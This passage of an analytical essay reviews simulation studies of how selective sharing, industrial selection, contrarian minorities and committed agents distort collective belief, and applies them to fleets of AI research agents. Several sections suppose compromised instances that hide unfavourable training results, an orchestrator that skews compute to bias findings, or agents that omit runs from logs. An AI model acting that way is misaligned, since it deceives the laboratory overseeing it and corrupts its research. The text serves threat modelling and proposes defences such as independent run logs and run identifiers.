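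In a fleet of 100 instances that all test the new method equally often, five selective reporters run 5 per cent of the trials. At a success rate of 0.55, that share is too small to outweigh the honest results, even with single-trial studies. At 0.51 it is large enough, because the break-even share is just under 4 per cent. Reporting only true results, the five would publish about 2.45 net failures for every 1.9 net successes from the 95 honest instances.

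A data skewer with the same number of trials would have to report a success rate of 27.5 per cent instead of 55 to do as much damage as a selective reporter with single-trial studies. To match a selective reporter with 10-trial studies, it would have to report 46 per cent, a mild distortion.

Single-trial studies are also easy to notice if anyone keeps records. A source that reports 20 of them, all failures, is either extremely unlucky or hiding results, because at a success rate of 0.55 an honest source would have such a run about once in eight million attempts. Studies of 10 trials are less conspicuous, but an honest source would still report five unfavourable ones in a row only about once in 800 attempts. Holman and Bruner's doctors would miss this pattern because their trust rule tests one report at a time, and 3.5 successes in 10 is well within what chance could produce. A selective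 reporter can be detected because its record lacks favourable results, but a propagandist with many names, or many instances that each publish one study, would leave no such record.

Weatherall and colleagues nevertheless think that selective sharing is often the better strategy, especially when the community is large and the problem hard. It costs little and leaves the propagandist with no research of its own for critics to attack. Forwarding every unlucky result from 20 scientists has the same effect as running 20 more studies of the same size and hiding the favourable ones. A producer that can split its budget into single trials needs fewer trials to match a sharer, about 18 per cent as many as the community runs when each scientist runs 10. That is still a large expense, which the sharer avoids.

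### Counting the same result twice

One objection to the selective sharing results is that the propagandist's success might depend on double counting. Policy makers in the simulation count an unlucky study twice if it reaches them from both the scientist and the propagandist, which a careful reader wouldn't do.

Weatherall and colleagues defend the double counting as realistic because repetition makes evidence more influential. When they reran the simulations without it, the pattern of results was the same, but the propagandist was less effective, particularly against policy makers who consulted many scientists.

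If repeats don't count, the propagandist can add only unlucky results from scientists the reader hasn't consulted. By the earlier calculation, the reader then needs to consult 44 per cent of the scientists to break even, instead of 79 per cent, at a success rate of 0.55 and 10 trials per study. The table shows the break-even share for a reader facing one selective aggregator.

| Trials per study | 0.55, repeats counted | 0.55, repeats removed | 0.51, repeats counted | 0.51, repeats removed |
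|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 82% | impossible | 96% |
| 10 | 79% | 44% | impossible | 85% |
| 100 | 8% | 8% | impossible | 61% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 25% | 20% |

"Impossible" means that the reader loses even if she reads every study ever run, because she sees each unlucky one twice. Double counting therefore explains all of the propagandist's advantage over readers who consult every scientist, but much less of the advantage over readers who consult only a few. The second kind of reader is more likely, since people use an aggregator to avoid reading everything.

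This makes the number of compromised instances in a fleet a poor measure of the danger. One is enough if it writes the summaries and the people in charge check only a fraction of the underlying results. Giving every training run an identifier would let readers discard repeats, which would cut their checking almost in half at a success rate of 0.55 and 10 runs per report.

### Readers who know about the selection

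The policy makers in the model take the propagandist's reports at face value. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that readers might instead allow for the filtering of evidence when they update their beliefs, but they did not simulate this adjustment.

A reader who knew the aggregator's exact selection rule could learn a lot from how few results it forwarded. Suppose she knows that 20 scientists each ran 10 trials, and that the aggregator forwards every result with more failures than successes and no others. She receives five reports, which together contain 15 more failures than successes. If she took them at face value, her credence in the true hypothesis, that B is better, would fall from 0.25 to 0.02. But she also knows that the other 15 studies had at least five successes each. A study has that many 74 per cent of the time if B is better and 50 per cent of the time if B is worse, so each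 unseen study adds about 0.40 to her log-odds. The 15 unseen studies together add 6.0, while the five reports subtract 3.0, so her credence rises from 0.25 to about 0.87.

This works only if she is right about what is missing. If she thought there were 10 scientists instead of 20, the same five reports would lower her credence. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which people decide one after another and each sees a selected sample of earlier decisions. Bayesian agents can correct for the selection and learn the truth, but arbitrarily small errors about how the sampling works can make learning fail persistently.

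A laboratory can detect selective reporting more easily than a member of the public can, because it can log every training run its instances start. The log shows how many results should exist, so the laboratory can tell that a summary covering five of 20 studies is incomplete. The laboratory has to keep this log independently of the instances, because a selective reporter could otherwise omit the same runs from the log that it omits from its summary.

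### When the evidence runs out

In the bandit model, the supply of misleading results is unlimited. In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, Schöppl criticises bandit models for giving too simple a picture of research and proposes an alternative in which the evidence is finite. In the simulation, 30 agents try to work out whether a hypothesis is true from nine pieces of evidence, only some of which bear on it. The agents know how the evidence relates to the hypothesis. They investigate, share their findings with about two neighbours each, and update by Bayes' rule.

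A quarter of the agents were selective reporters, who had immediate access to any misleading evidence and shared only that. Between steps 10 and 50, they roughly doubled the group's average error, measured against the belief that all nine pieces of evidence together would justify. The averages covered 100 runs, including the roughly 20 per cent in which no evidence was misleading and the selective reporters had nothing to share. In a second experiment, a quarter of the agents investigated and shared the least informative evidence first, which also raised the error, but by less.

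The damage fades in the long run because the honest agents eventually find the rest of the evidence. The misleading agents also help a little, since they contribute real pieces of evidence that the group needs. Schöppl regards these conditions as close to a best case for science, so the doubled error is a reason for concern rather than an estimate of what would happen in practice.

The two models suit different research questions. If a fleet is analysing a fixed set of logs or documents, the evidence is finite, so a selective reporter can only delay the right answer. Even so, a laboratory that asked for the fleet's answer at step 30 would get a worse one than without the selective reporters. If the fleet can keep launching new training runs, as in the comparison of the two methods, unlucky results will keep appearing as long as anyone runs small experiments.

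O'Connor and Weatherall (2019) caution more generally in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science* that their models isolate one cause by leaving out others, which might cancel the effect or change it seriously. They recommend combining such results with historical and empirical work. The tobacco simulation can be compared with a good historical record, but no comparable record exists for fleets of research agents.

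### The journalist who gives both sides

An aggregator can distort the evidence without meaning to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policy makers' only source. The journalist follows the Fairness Doctrine, a rule that from 1949 to 1987 required American broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way. Each round, the journalist randomly picks one result that favours A and one that favours B. If one side has no new result, the journalist repeats that side's result from the previous round.

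They compared balanced reporting with a journalist who shares two results chosen at random and one who shares everything. The simulations used complete networks of 6 to 20 scientists, with 5 to 20 trials each and success rates of 0.55 to 0.7. Balance never improved the policy makers' beliefs and often made them much less accurate at the moment the scientists agreed. It did not reverse those beliefs, because B really is better, so results in its favour are slightly stronger on average and policy makers still drift towards the truth.

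Readers of balanced reporting change their beliefs slowly. At a success rate of 0.55 with 10 trials per study, the average favourable result has 3.6 net successes and the average unfavourable one has 3.0 net failures, so reporting one of each adds only about 0.5 net successes. Two randomly chosen results add 2 on average. If 10 scientists are all testing B, a reader who starts at 0.25 would need about 54 rounds of balanced reporting to reach 0.99, compared with 14 rounds of random reporting, or three rounds if she saw every result. Her decision in round 10 would depend on which journalist she read.

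Balanced reporting can permanently mislead readers who are estimating a quantity rather than choosing between two options. Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, modelled readers who use 1,000 reports to estimate the average and spread of some kind of event, such as the severity of hurricane seasons. Readers who saw a representative sample formed accurate beliefs. A balanced journalist, however, reported equal numbers of events above and below a socially accepted neutral point. If the neutral point is 0 and events average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the balanced reports average about 0.38, and more reports of the same kind won't correct the estimate.

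Mohseni and colleagues also modelled journalists who report only extreme events. If these journalists leave out every event within 1 of the neutral point in the same example, their reports average about 1.66. Balance can partly correct this exaggeration, and it reduced the average error in the simulations when other distortions were present. Both practices do the most harm when the accepted neutral point is far from the truth, so an old mistake about what is normal distorts the reports that could have corrected it.

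The readers in these simulations accepted every report. When Mohseni and colleagues gave them a confirmation bias, making them more likely to ignore reports far from their existing beliefs, both balanced and extreme reporting could split them into groups with opposed beliefs. An aggregator instructed to present both sides of the comparison between the two training methods could have the same effect on a divided team, even if no instance in the fleet were compromised.

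## Choosing which honest researchers get resources: the industrial selection model

A funder can lead a research community to the wrong conclusion by giving some researchers more money than others, even if every researcher is honest and publishes every result. Holman and Bruner (2017) modelled this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, two years after their simulation of the drug company with skewed data. In the new model, the company looks for researchers whose methods already make its product look good and pays them to do more of the same work, without producing or hiding any data itself.

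### The anti-arrhythmic drugs

Arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats, set off most heart attacks, so some cardiologists expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that most patients with arrhythmias needed no treatment. Researchers around him treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients died.

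Other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth and a colleague named Winkle, tested whether a drug suppressed arrhythmias and used the result as a surrogate endpoint, or stand-in, for survival. The test took days or weeks, while measuring survival took years and cost far more.

Drug companies funded research that used the quick method. They also held a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting deaths was unreasonably expensive, and another said that Lown's way of classifying patients was unsuitable for research. During the early 1980s, arrhythmia suppression became the default measure, even among researchers without industry funding.

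In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate from a 1995 history of the disaster that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner argue that the companies selected these researchers rather than corrupting them. Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. Winkle also took industry money, but when he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Many industry-funded researchers went on to help lead the trial that exposed the danger. Money may still have influenced some researchers' judgement, and Holman and Bruner accept that conflicts of interest existed. A simulation can exclude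 that influence.

### The model

The model starts from the bandit game with 20 researchers. Option A is no treatment, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and option B is the drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Holman and Bruner made three changes. First, researchers differ in productivity, so each runs her own number of trials per round, E, which starts at a random value between 50 and 100. Second, they differ in method. They study the same patients but disagree about what counts as a success, so researcher i finds success rates of pᵢ(A) and pᵢ(B), drawn from normal distributions centred on the true rates with variance σ². Third, researchers leave and newcomers replace them.

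In each round:

1. Each researcher runs E trials of the option she favours, then shares results and updates as in the basic model.
2. The company pays for F extra trials by every researcher whose method flatters the drug enough, meaning that pᵢ(B) > p(B) + T.
3. With probability 0.02, one randomly chosen researcher leaves. A newcomer arrives with random beliefs and productivity, and copies the method of researcher k with probability Eₖ divided by the total E of all the researchers she could copy.

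No researcher changes her method or her beliefs because of the money. In the main simulations the threshold T was 0.03 and F was 0, 20 or 100. At that threshold the company funds anyone whose method puts the drug above 48 per cent, including some who find it slightly worse than no treatment.

When all the researchers used the same method, the company had nobody to select and made no difference. The more their methods varied, the less often the community settled on the better option, and company funding made this worse, especially when F was large. This pattern generally held in both sparse and dense networks.

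Varied methods did harm even without a company, as many communities with moderate σ² ended with everyone using the drug. Copying probably explains this, because over time one founder's method replaces all the others. If σ is 0.05, about 24 per cent of founders have a method that makes the drug look better than no treatment, so roughly a quarter of communities should eventually settle on such a method.

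### How a minority's method takes over

Suppose five of the 20 researchers measure arrhythmias and find a success rate of 0.53 for the drug. The other 15 measure survival and find 0.45. Both groups find 0.50 for no treatment, and each researcher runs 75 trials a round before any funding. (The paper does not work through this example; the figures follow from its rules.)

Without funding, the five run 25 per cent of the trials. If the company pays each of them to run another 100 trials, their share rises to 44 per cent. A newcomer's chance of learning their method rises by about the same amount, and once she has learned it, she qualifies for funding too. The group gains about one member for every five departures.

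The break-even share, the gap divided by the bias, is 0.05/0.08, or 62.5 per cent of the trials on the drug. If all 20 researchers test the drug, nine funded members are enough to exceed that share. Growing from five funded members to nine takes about 20 departures, or 1,000 rounds.

| Extra trials per funded researcher (F) | Chance that one researcher's method takes over | Chance that the method of five takes over | Members needed to exceed break-even |
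|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 13 of 20 |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 12 of 20 |
| 100 | 54% | 98% | 9 of 20 |

No agent in this community is biased. An auditor who repeated any of the studies with the same method would get the same answer. Holman and Bruner point out that in the real case, a whistleblower would have had nothing to report.

A fleet could go wrong much faster, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to leave. Suppose 20 of the 100 instances in the training example judge refusals with a quick keyword check, which puts the new method at 45 per cent. The other 80 read whole transcripts and find the true figure, 55 per cent. If all 100 test the new method, the pooled results will favour the standard method once the 20 do more than half of the runs. The one compromised agent, an orchestrator that allocates compute, could bring this about by giving each of the 20 just over four times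 as many runs as each of the others, without running any experiments itself.

### Merit-based grants

Holman and Bruner tested independent grants as a remedy by adding a public funder, named after the US National Science Foundation, that supported every researcher who ran more than 75 trials a round. The grants made the community less accurate under a meritocratic policy, which counted company-funded trials towards the 75, and significantly more accurate under a selective policy, which excluded them.

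The difference comes from the thresholds. Half of the researchers run more than 75 trials on their own, which qualifies them for a public grant. With 20 extra trials from the company, anyone who would otherwise run more than 55 also qualifies, which is 90 per cent of those it funds. If the grant pays for 100 more trials, the average company-funded researcher goes from 95 trials to 185 and the average unfunded one from 75 to 125. The company-funded researchers' lead therefore grows from 27 per cent to 48 per cent. Under the selective policy, half of each group gets the grant and the lead shrinks to 16 per cent. In the anti-arrhythmic case, many industry-funded researchers also held grants from the National Institutes of Health.

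The selective policy works only if the public funder knows who has taken industry money. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the simulated funder has this information by assumption, while real disclosures of financial interests are seriously flawed. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, note that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships. A database search found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged Meta's funding. Because the first number counts people and the second counts publications, they don't give a rate of non-disclosure. But the paper also reports several cases in which authors disclosed industry funding and still declared no competing interests.

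A laboratory is better placed because it can record how much compute each instance received. It could then weight each method's results equally, regardless of how many runs the method received. This would fail if an orchestrating agent could edit the record.

### A funder that has to learn

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto mainly object that the company in the original model knows every researcher's pᵢ(B) in advance, which no real funder does. They suspected that this assumption produced the result.

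In their own model, the company learns by trial and error which of 100 scientists to fund over 400 rounds. It estimates how useful each scientist is to fund, and raises or lowers that estimate depending on whether the latest result suits the company. Because it learns nothing about scientists it doesn't fund, it makes half of its choices at random. A company that never chose at random kept funding scientists who happened to give favourable results early on, and failed. The scientists' chances of confirming the true hypothesis averaged 55 per cent, and the spread varied between simulations.

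To their surprise, the company still disrupted the consensus, and when methods varied enough, it moved the scientists to the false hypothesis. When they added a second funder that chose scientists at random, the company could still succeed, but only if methods varied more. They suggest that public funders consider lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check. But they didn't simulate a merit-based funder, so the case for lotteries over merit-based funding depends on comparing two different models.

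This company knows less than the original one but has more power over who does research, because scientists in this model do none without funding. Holman and Bruner's unfunded researchers still run 50 to 100 trials a round. The random funder may therefore help largely by funding scientists the company would have left idle.

### Whether varied methods protect a community

In both models, diversity makes the community easier to capture, whereas philosophers of science such as Helen Longino have argued that a variety of viewpoints helps a community catch its own biases. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto conclude only that commercial interests can exploit diversity, not that it is bad for science.

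The models also give diversity very little chance to help. Methods differ only in how far their results stray from the truth, and no agent asks why two groups keep getting different answers, whereas real cardiologists did eventually test the surrogate measure against deaths. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, another modelling study, found that moderate evaluative diversity can, under certain conditions, lead scientists to more satisfying results than they would reach in a homogeneous community. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also consider diversity of practice crucial, but warn that the mechanisms producing it can do harm if they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory.

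A regulator can limit a company's choice of methods by insisting on one standard of evidence. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending pharmaceutical science*, argues that drug approval rules already do this, but that patents can give some companies enough money to practise industrial selection. But a single standard protects patients only if it is the right one, and the makers of anti-arrhythmic drugs tried to influence the standard.

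### Sound research on a different question

A funder can also select by topic, and the research it funds may then have no flaws. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly established that asbestos causes lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues explain that the industry could use this true finding to obscure the role of cigarettes. They add that industrial selection and selective sharing reinforce each other, because extra funding produces more of the results a propagandist wants to share.

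*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) shows how accurate research of this kind can mislead a rational reader. Its main example is Coca-Cola, which funded and promoted research on exercise and weight. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 0.4 to the claim that inactivity does. When she learns that obesity has risen, these probabilities rise to about 0.77 and 0.52. She then reads enough good research to become certain that inactivity leads to obesity. Her probability for the claim about sugary drinks drops to 0.63, because inactivity now accounts for some of the rise in obesity. She has reasoned correctly, but she is misled because the company paid for research on one cause and not the other.

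Companies can select researchers by granting access to data as well as money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election. The two academic leads already had ties to Meta, they could recruit only people who had worked with the company on an earlier project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

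Defensible choices of method mattered here too. One of the studies found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, was 0.015. It rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. In its own research on the benefits of its platform for well-being, Meta had treated anything below 0.1 as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not accuse the academics of misconduct. They worry that researchers selected by a company will publish more, rise faster and become the editors and reviewers who decide what everyone else can publish.

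## A minority that will not accept the evidence: the climate science simulation

A biased minority has less power over researchers who keep receiving evidence whatever they believe. Agents in the bandit models can get stuck in a mistake because they stop testing the better option, but temperature data keep arriving even if climate scientists doubt global warming. *Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) simulated scientists who learned from the real temperature record and a minority who refused to accept what it showed. The scientists still reached the right conclusion, though usually later, while members of the public who listened to both groups could remain undecided.

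The idea for the simulation came from *Seepage* (Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, 2015), which argued that contrarian talking points affect climate scientists as well as the public. One of its examples was the "pause", a decade of apparently slower warming after 1998. Contrarians claimed that warming had stopped, and scientists later published more than 200 papers about the pause, although there was little or no statistical evidence for it. In 2015 the evidence that contrarians had caused this interest was only circumstantial. The simulation tests whether such an effect is possible.

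### How the agents learn

The simulation has 1,000 agents, some of them scientists and the rest contrarians. All of them start with a credence of 1 per cent that the climate is changing. In each year from 1953 to 2017:

1. Every agent adds the year's global average temperature to its memory and fits a straight line through the years it remembers. The slope of the line, β, is its estimate of the warming trend.
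2. It updates its credence on that slope.
3. In each of five rounds of communication, every agent receives one slope from a randomly chosen communicator and updates again.

To update, an agent turns the slope into a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours warming over no warming. It then multiplies its odds by that ratio:

LR = 10^(β − S)

new odds = old odds × LR

S is the skew, an amount the agent subtracts from every trend before interpreting it. Since about 1970 the Earth has warmed by roughly 0.018 °C a year. An agent with no skew multiplies its odds by about 1.04 when it sees this trend. With a skew of 0.015 °C a year, it multiplies them by only 1.007, so it learns almost nothing.

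In the main simulations, scientists and contrarians differ in three settings.

| Setting | Scientists | Contrarians |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | GISTEMP (NASA) | HadCRUT4 (UK Met Office) |
| Memory window | 15 years | 3 years |
| Skew (S) | 0 | 0.015 |

HadCRUT4 lacks data for much of the Arctic, which is warming fastest, so it understates the global trend. The three-year window represents the habit of picking short periods in which temperatures happened to fall.

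Contrarians send scientists the slope they calculated, without the skew. These measurements are true, although they cover periods too short to mean much. The likelihood ratio they send the public includes the skew, so they act as data skewers only toward the public.

### What happened with and without contrarians

Without contrarians, the scientists were virtually certain of climate change by around 2000. This held for both datasets and for memory windows of 3, 10, 15 and 30 years, although beliefs fluctuated more with the three-year window. Another 1,000 agents, representing the public, saw no data and relied on what the scientists told them. They reached the same conclusion somewhat later.

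A second simulation tested which conditions would let an agent keep denying the evidence. Agents with a three-year memory window and no skew still came to accept climate change, so a short memory wasn't enough. Agents with a skew of 0.015 never accepted it, whatever the length of their window.

Lewandowsky and colleagues then mixed the two groups, making 3, 10 or 20 per cent of the agents contrarian. Surveys have found that no more than 3 per cent of practising climate scientists are contrarian, so the higher figures allow for bloggers and think tanks that join the debate. The contrarians' share of all messages was equal to their share of the agents, higher than that (double, for example), or half.

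| Contrarian share of messages | Scientists | Public by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Virtually certain by about 2000 | Accepts climate change |
| 3% | No clear delay | Accepts climate change |
| 20% | Delayed, but certain by 2017 | Accepts climate change, but later |
| 50% | Delayed most clearly, but certain by 2017 | Remains undecided |

The paper plots these results without stating the delays in years or the public's final credence. But the scientists were certain by about 2000 without contrarians and by the end of 2017 in every mixed group, so the delay was at most about 17 years. The evidence that contrarians could have affected scientists during the pause was weaker than the evidence for an overall delay. Beliefs after 1990 clearly differed from those in the group without contrarians only when contrarians supplied at least 20 per cent of the messages.

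The contrarians never changed their position, even when nearly all the slopes they received came from scientists. They subtracted the skew from other agents' slopes as well as their own, so more communication didn't persuade them.

### Why the scientists were late but not wrong

Every agent in this simulation begins almost certain that the climate is not changing. Bandit agents this sceptical of the better option would never test it, but these agents receive a new temperature every year whatever they believe, so the same starting point still leads to the truth. Lewandowsky and colleagues think this independent evidence explains why their contrarians did not reverse the consensus, although committed minorities in other studies have.

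That explanation is correct but incomplete. The contrarians were also weak opponents, because the messages they sent to scientists contained no skew. The slope through three yearly temperatures is half the difference between the last and the first, and over many years the fluctuations in these slopes largely cancel, leaving the long-term trend. The first simulation included agents with the contrarians' dataset and memory window but no skew, and they too became virtually certain by about 2000. Under these rules, a scientist who heard only from contrarians would therefore have learned the truth eventually, so no number of contrarians could have produced a false consensus among the scientists.

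The cause of the delay is less clear, because the contrarians used both a different dataset and a different window from the scientists. A three-year slope is erratic, but on average it isn't much lower than a 15-year one. Some of the delay may therefore come from HadCRUT4, which also produced slower learning in the first simulation.

The agents also give short trends far too much weight. The likelihood ratio depends only on the slope, so three years of data count for as much as 30 years with the same slope. If yearly fluctuations are independent, a three-year slope is about 12 times as uncertain as a 15-year one, and a statistician combining the two would give the three-year slope less than 1 per cent of the weight. Scientists who weighted trends this way would barely change their beliefs in response to the contrarians' messages. The agents combine evidence in a Bayesian way, but the formula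 for the strength of that evidence is a simplification.

A laboratory could give its fleet the same protection by testing both training methods every week, whichever one the instances prefer, and sending every instance the raw results with their sample sizes. This would prevent the fleet from abandoning a method for lack of new data, but some of the compute would always go to the method that looks worse.

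### How much depends on the skew

The scientists would face a harder problem if contrarians sent them skewed slopes. The paper did not simulate this, but its equations show when the evidence would start to point the wrong way. Let g be the true yearly trend and r the contrarian share of messages. Each year a scientist sees the data once and receives five messages, so the exponents of the likelihood ratios add up, on average, to

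6g − 5rS

The scientist drifts towards the truth if this is positive, so the scientist's break-even share of messages is 6g/5S. Members of the public see no data of their own, so their break-even share is g/S, the same as in Holman and Bruner's model.

| Skew (S) | Break-even share for scientists | Break-even share for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.03 | 72% | 60% |
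| 0.05 | 43% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 18% |

These figures assume steady warming of 0.018 °C a year. "Impossible" means that even if every message came from a contrarian, the average evidence would still slightly favour warming. But at a skew of 0.1, contrarians who supplied a quarter of the messages could lead the scientists to the wrong conclusion, even though each scientist looked at the temperature record every year. Direct access to the data helps only a little when an agent gives it no more weight than any one of five messages. Whether contrarians merely delay a consensus or reverse it therefore depends on the ratio of the skew to the true trend, as well as on the supply of new evidence.

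(The equations as printed seem to give slower learning than the paper reports. With slopes in °C a year, an unbiased scientist would need about 37 years of steady warming to go from a credence of 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The break-even shares don't depend on the speed of learning.)

The table also suggests that contrarians delayed the public's acceptance of the consensus but did not block it permanently. When half of the messages carry a skew of 0.015, the average exponent during steady warming is 0.0105, which still favours the truth but is only 58 per cent of what it would be without contrarians. Before about 1970 there was little warming, so the skewed messages would have made the public even more sceptical than it was at the start. The public then had to overcome that added scepticism with weaker evidence, and it was still undecided when the record ended in 2017. Lewandowsky and colleagues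 say that contrarians can prevent the public from accepting the consensus. The public in their model would probably accept it eventually if warming continued, but a government that had to act in 2017 would have faced an undecided electorate.

### Does the simulated public resemble the real one?

Lewandowsky and colleagues think the 50 per cent condition best describes the United States, where surveys at the time found that about 70 per cent of people believed global warming was happening. In most of the other conditions, the simulated public became nearly certain, which fits the surveys less well. The researchers point to a study of leading American newspapers, which found that more than half of the coverage from 1988 to 2002 balanced scientific and contrarian views. But another study found that only 17 per cent of media articles on climate change in 2011 and 2012 cited contrarians.

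The match with opinion surveys is weak support for the model, partly because the 50 per cent condition was chosen to fit the surveys. The simulated public also reached a similar level of acceptance of climate change 20 years later than real Americans did. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no political views and don't judge the credibility of a source.

Real people may also be more sensitive to a small minority than the simulated public. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which support for environmental policies fell significantly when people read that 80 per cent of scientists agreed, rather than 98 per cent. The simulation can't reproduce this effect because its public forms no opinion about how many scientists agree. Its finding that the public can tolerate 20 per cent contrarian messages is therefore probably optimistic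 for human readers. A team that reads a fleet's conclusions might lose confidence in a correct finding because a few instances dissent, even if the data from those instances barely change the pooled estimate.

One possible defence is to prepare listeners in advance. Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues later simulated this approach in *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (2022). Two of them had also worked on the climate model.

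### When a steady supply of evidence is not enough

Other models show that agents can keep receiving true evidence and still get the answer wrong. Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2021), in *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?*, modelled people who receive honest news mixed with false messages from a manipulator and can't tell the two apart. If each piece of honest news points to the truth with probability p, a person who relies only on her own news will end up wrong when false messages make up more than 1 − 1/(2p) of what she receives. This threshold is 29 per cent when honest news is right 70 per cent of the time, and 9 per cent when it is right only 55 per cent of the time.

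The people in this model also average their neighbours' beliefs with their own, which can correct errors or spread them. Some people know the truth and never change their minds. In a dense network, a fixed number of these people can protect the whole group however large it grows. A sparse network may need more of them as it grows, and their positions matter. Without enough protection, a manipulator can mislead almost everyone by targeting only a fraction of the population.

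Enough agents also have to see the evidence directly. *Social Effects in Science* (2009) simulated 1,024 agents on a grid, each influenced by its four neighbours, and let only some of them run experiments. Unless enough agents ran experiments, the group never reached a consensus on the better theory, no matter how much weight the experimenters gave to their own observations. Agents in clusters where no one ran experiments reinforced each other's mistaken views. In the climate simulation, every scientist reads the temperature record, so no such cluster can form.

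Plenty of data also does not help if each group sees only the part that supports its own theory. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) models the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning releases a substance called phlogiston or consumes oxygen. Agents who observed gases favoured phlogiston, while those who observed changes in mass favoured oxygen. The two groups exchanged predictions under each theory, along with the uncertainty of those predictions, but still disagreed. The gas observers' support for oxygen depended on whether the mass observers also told them how well each theory fitted the evidence.

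## Committed minorities on networks: from human groups to language models

A fleet's conventions, such as whether it labels an unfinished run "aborted" or "incomplete", are not based on evidence, so committed agents can overturn one without reporting any data. Researchers measure how many committed agents this takes with the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word.

### A tipping point at 10 per cent

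Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analysed a version with two words, A and B. Each agent keeps a list of the words it knows. At every step:

1. A randomly chosen speaker says a word from its list to a random listener. If it has both words, it picks one at random.
2. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete the other word from their lists.
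3. If the listener doesn't have it, the listener adds it.

Every agent starts with only the word B, except the committed agents, who always say A. In most models of this kind, a population that has agreed on a word keeps it forever (*The Emergence of Consensus*, 2017), so only the committed agents make a change possible. Xie and colleagues put the critical fraction of committed agents at 9.8 per cent in a large population where everyone can talk to everyone.

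The threshold exists because agents that the committed minority has only half persuaded also spread A. An agent that knows only B and hears A adds A to its list. If it hears B next, which is likely while most agents use B, it deletes A again. But while it has both words, it says A half the time, and if it hears A again, it deletes B.

In Xie and colleagues' equations, a population with 5 per cent committed agents settles into a balance where 89 per cent of agents still use only B and about 9 per cent of the words spoken are A. With 9.8 per cent committed, 65 per cent use only B and 27 per cent of the words spoken are A. There is also a point of no return, which a population with 5 per cent committed reaches when the share of agents using only B falls to roughly 45 per cent. Adding committed agents moves the balance and the point of no return towards each other until they meet at 9.8 per cent.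 Beyond that, the whole population ends up using only A.

Below the critical fraction, a run of chance meetings can still tip the population, but the average time before this happens grows exponentially with the number of agents. Above it, the time to full agreement grows only logarithmically. A fleet of 100 agents with a committed fraction slightly below critical is therefore less safe than a fleet of 10,000 with the same fraction.

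Human groups seem harder to tip. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues had people coordinate on names in pairs, while a committed minority promoted a new name whatever the others did. They found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Xie's agents can forget a word after a single conversation, and people are probably slower to give one up. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli list theoretical models with thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent. They also cite observations outside the laboratory, which range from 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

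### Language models that tip at 2 or 67 per cent

Ashery and colleagues had language models play the game. In most of their tests, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each copy gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and its prompt included its last five rounds. The prompt didn't mention a larger group, but each population still settled on a single word.

The populations did not settle on every word equally often, even when individual agents had no initial preference. For example, copies of Llama 3.1 70B choosing between the letters Q and M picked each about half the time in the first round, but a preference appeared by the third. An agent that had said M and heard Q, then said Q and heard M, picked M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this led populations to usually settle on M,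 making it the strong convention and Q the weak one.

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents who used the other. They counted a flip when 95 per cent of recent conversations succeeded. Overturning the strong convention took more committed agents than overturning the weak one. The critical fraction ranged from 2 per cent in Llama 3 70B to 67 per cent, a majority, in Llama 2 70B. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents.

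Part of this range may come from differences between the tests rather than between the models. The Llama 3 populations had 48 agents instead of 24, a memory of three rounds instead of five, and a different time limit. Two per cent of 48 is a single agent, so the test could not have found a smaller minority. Still, the gap between 2 and 67 per cent is too large to dismiss, and the choice of letter mattered within each model. An attacker who wants a fleet to adopt something its model already leans towards may need almost no compromised instances.

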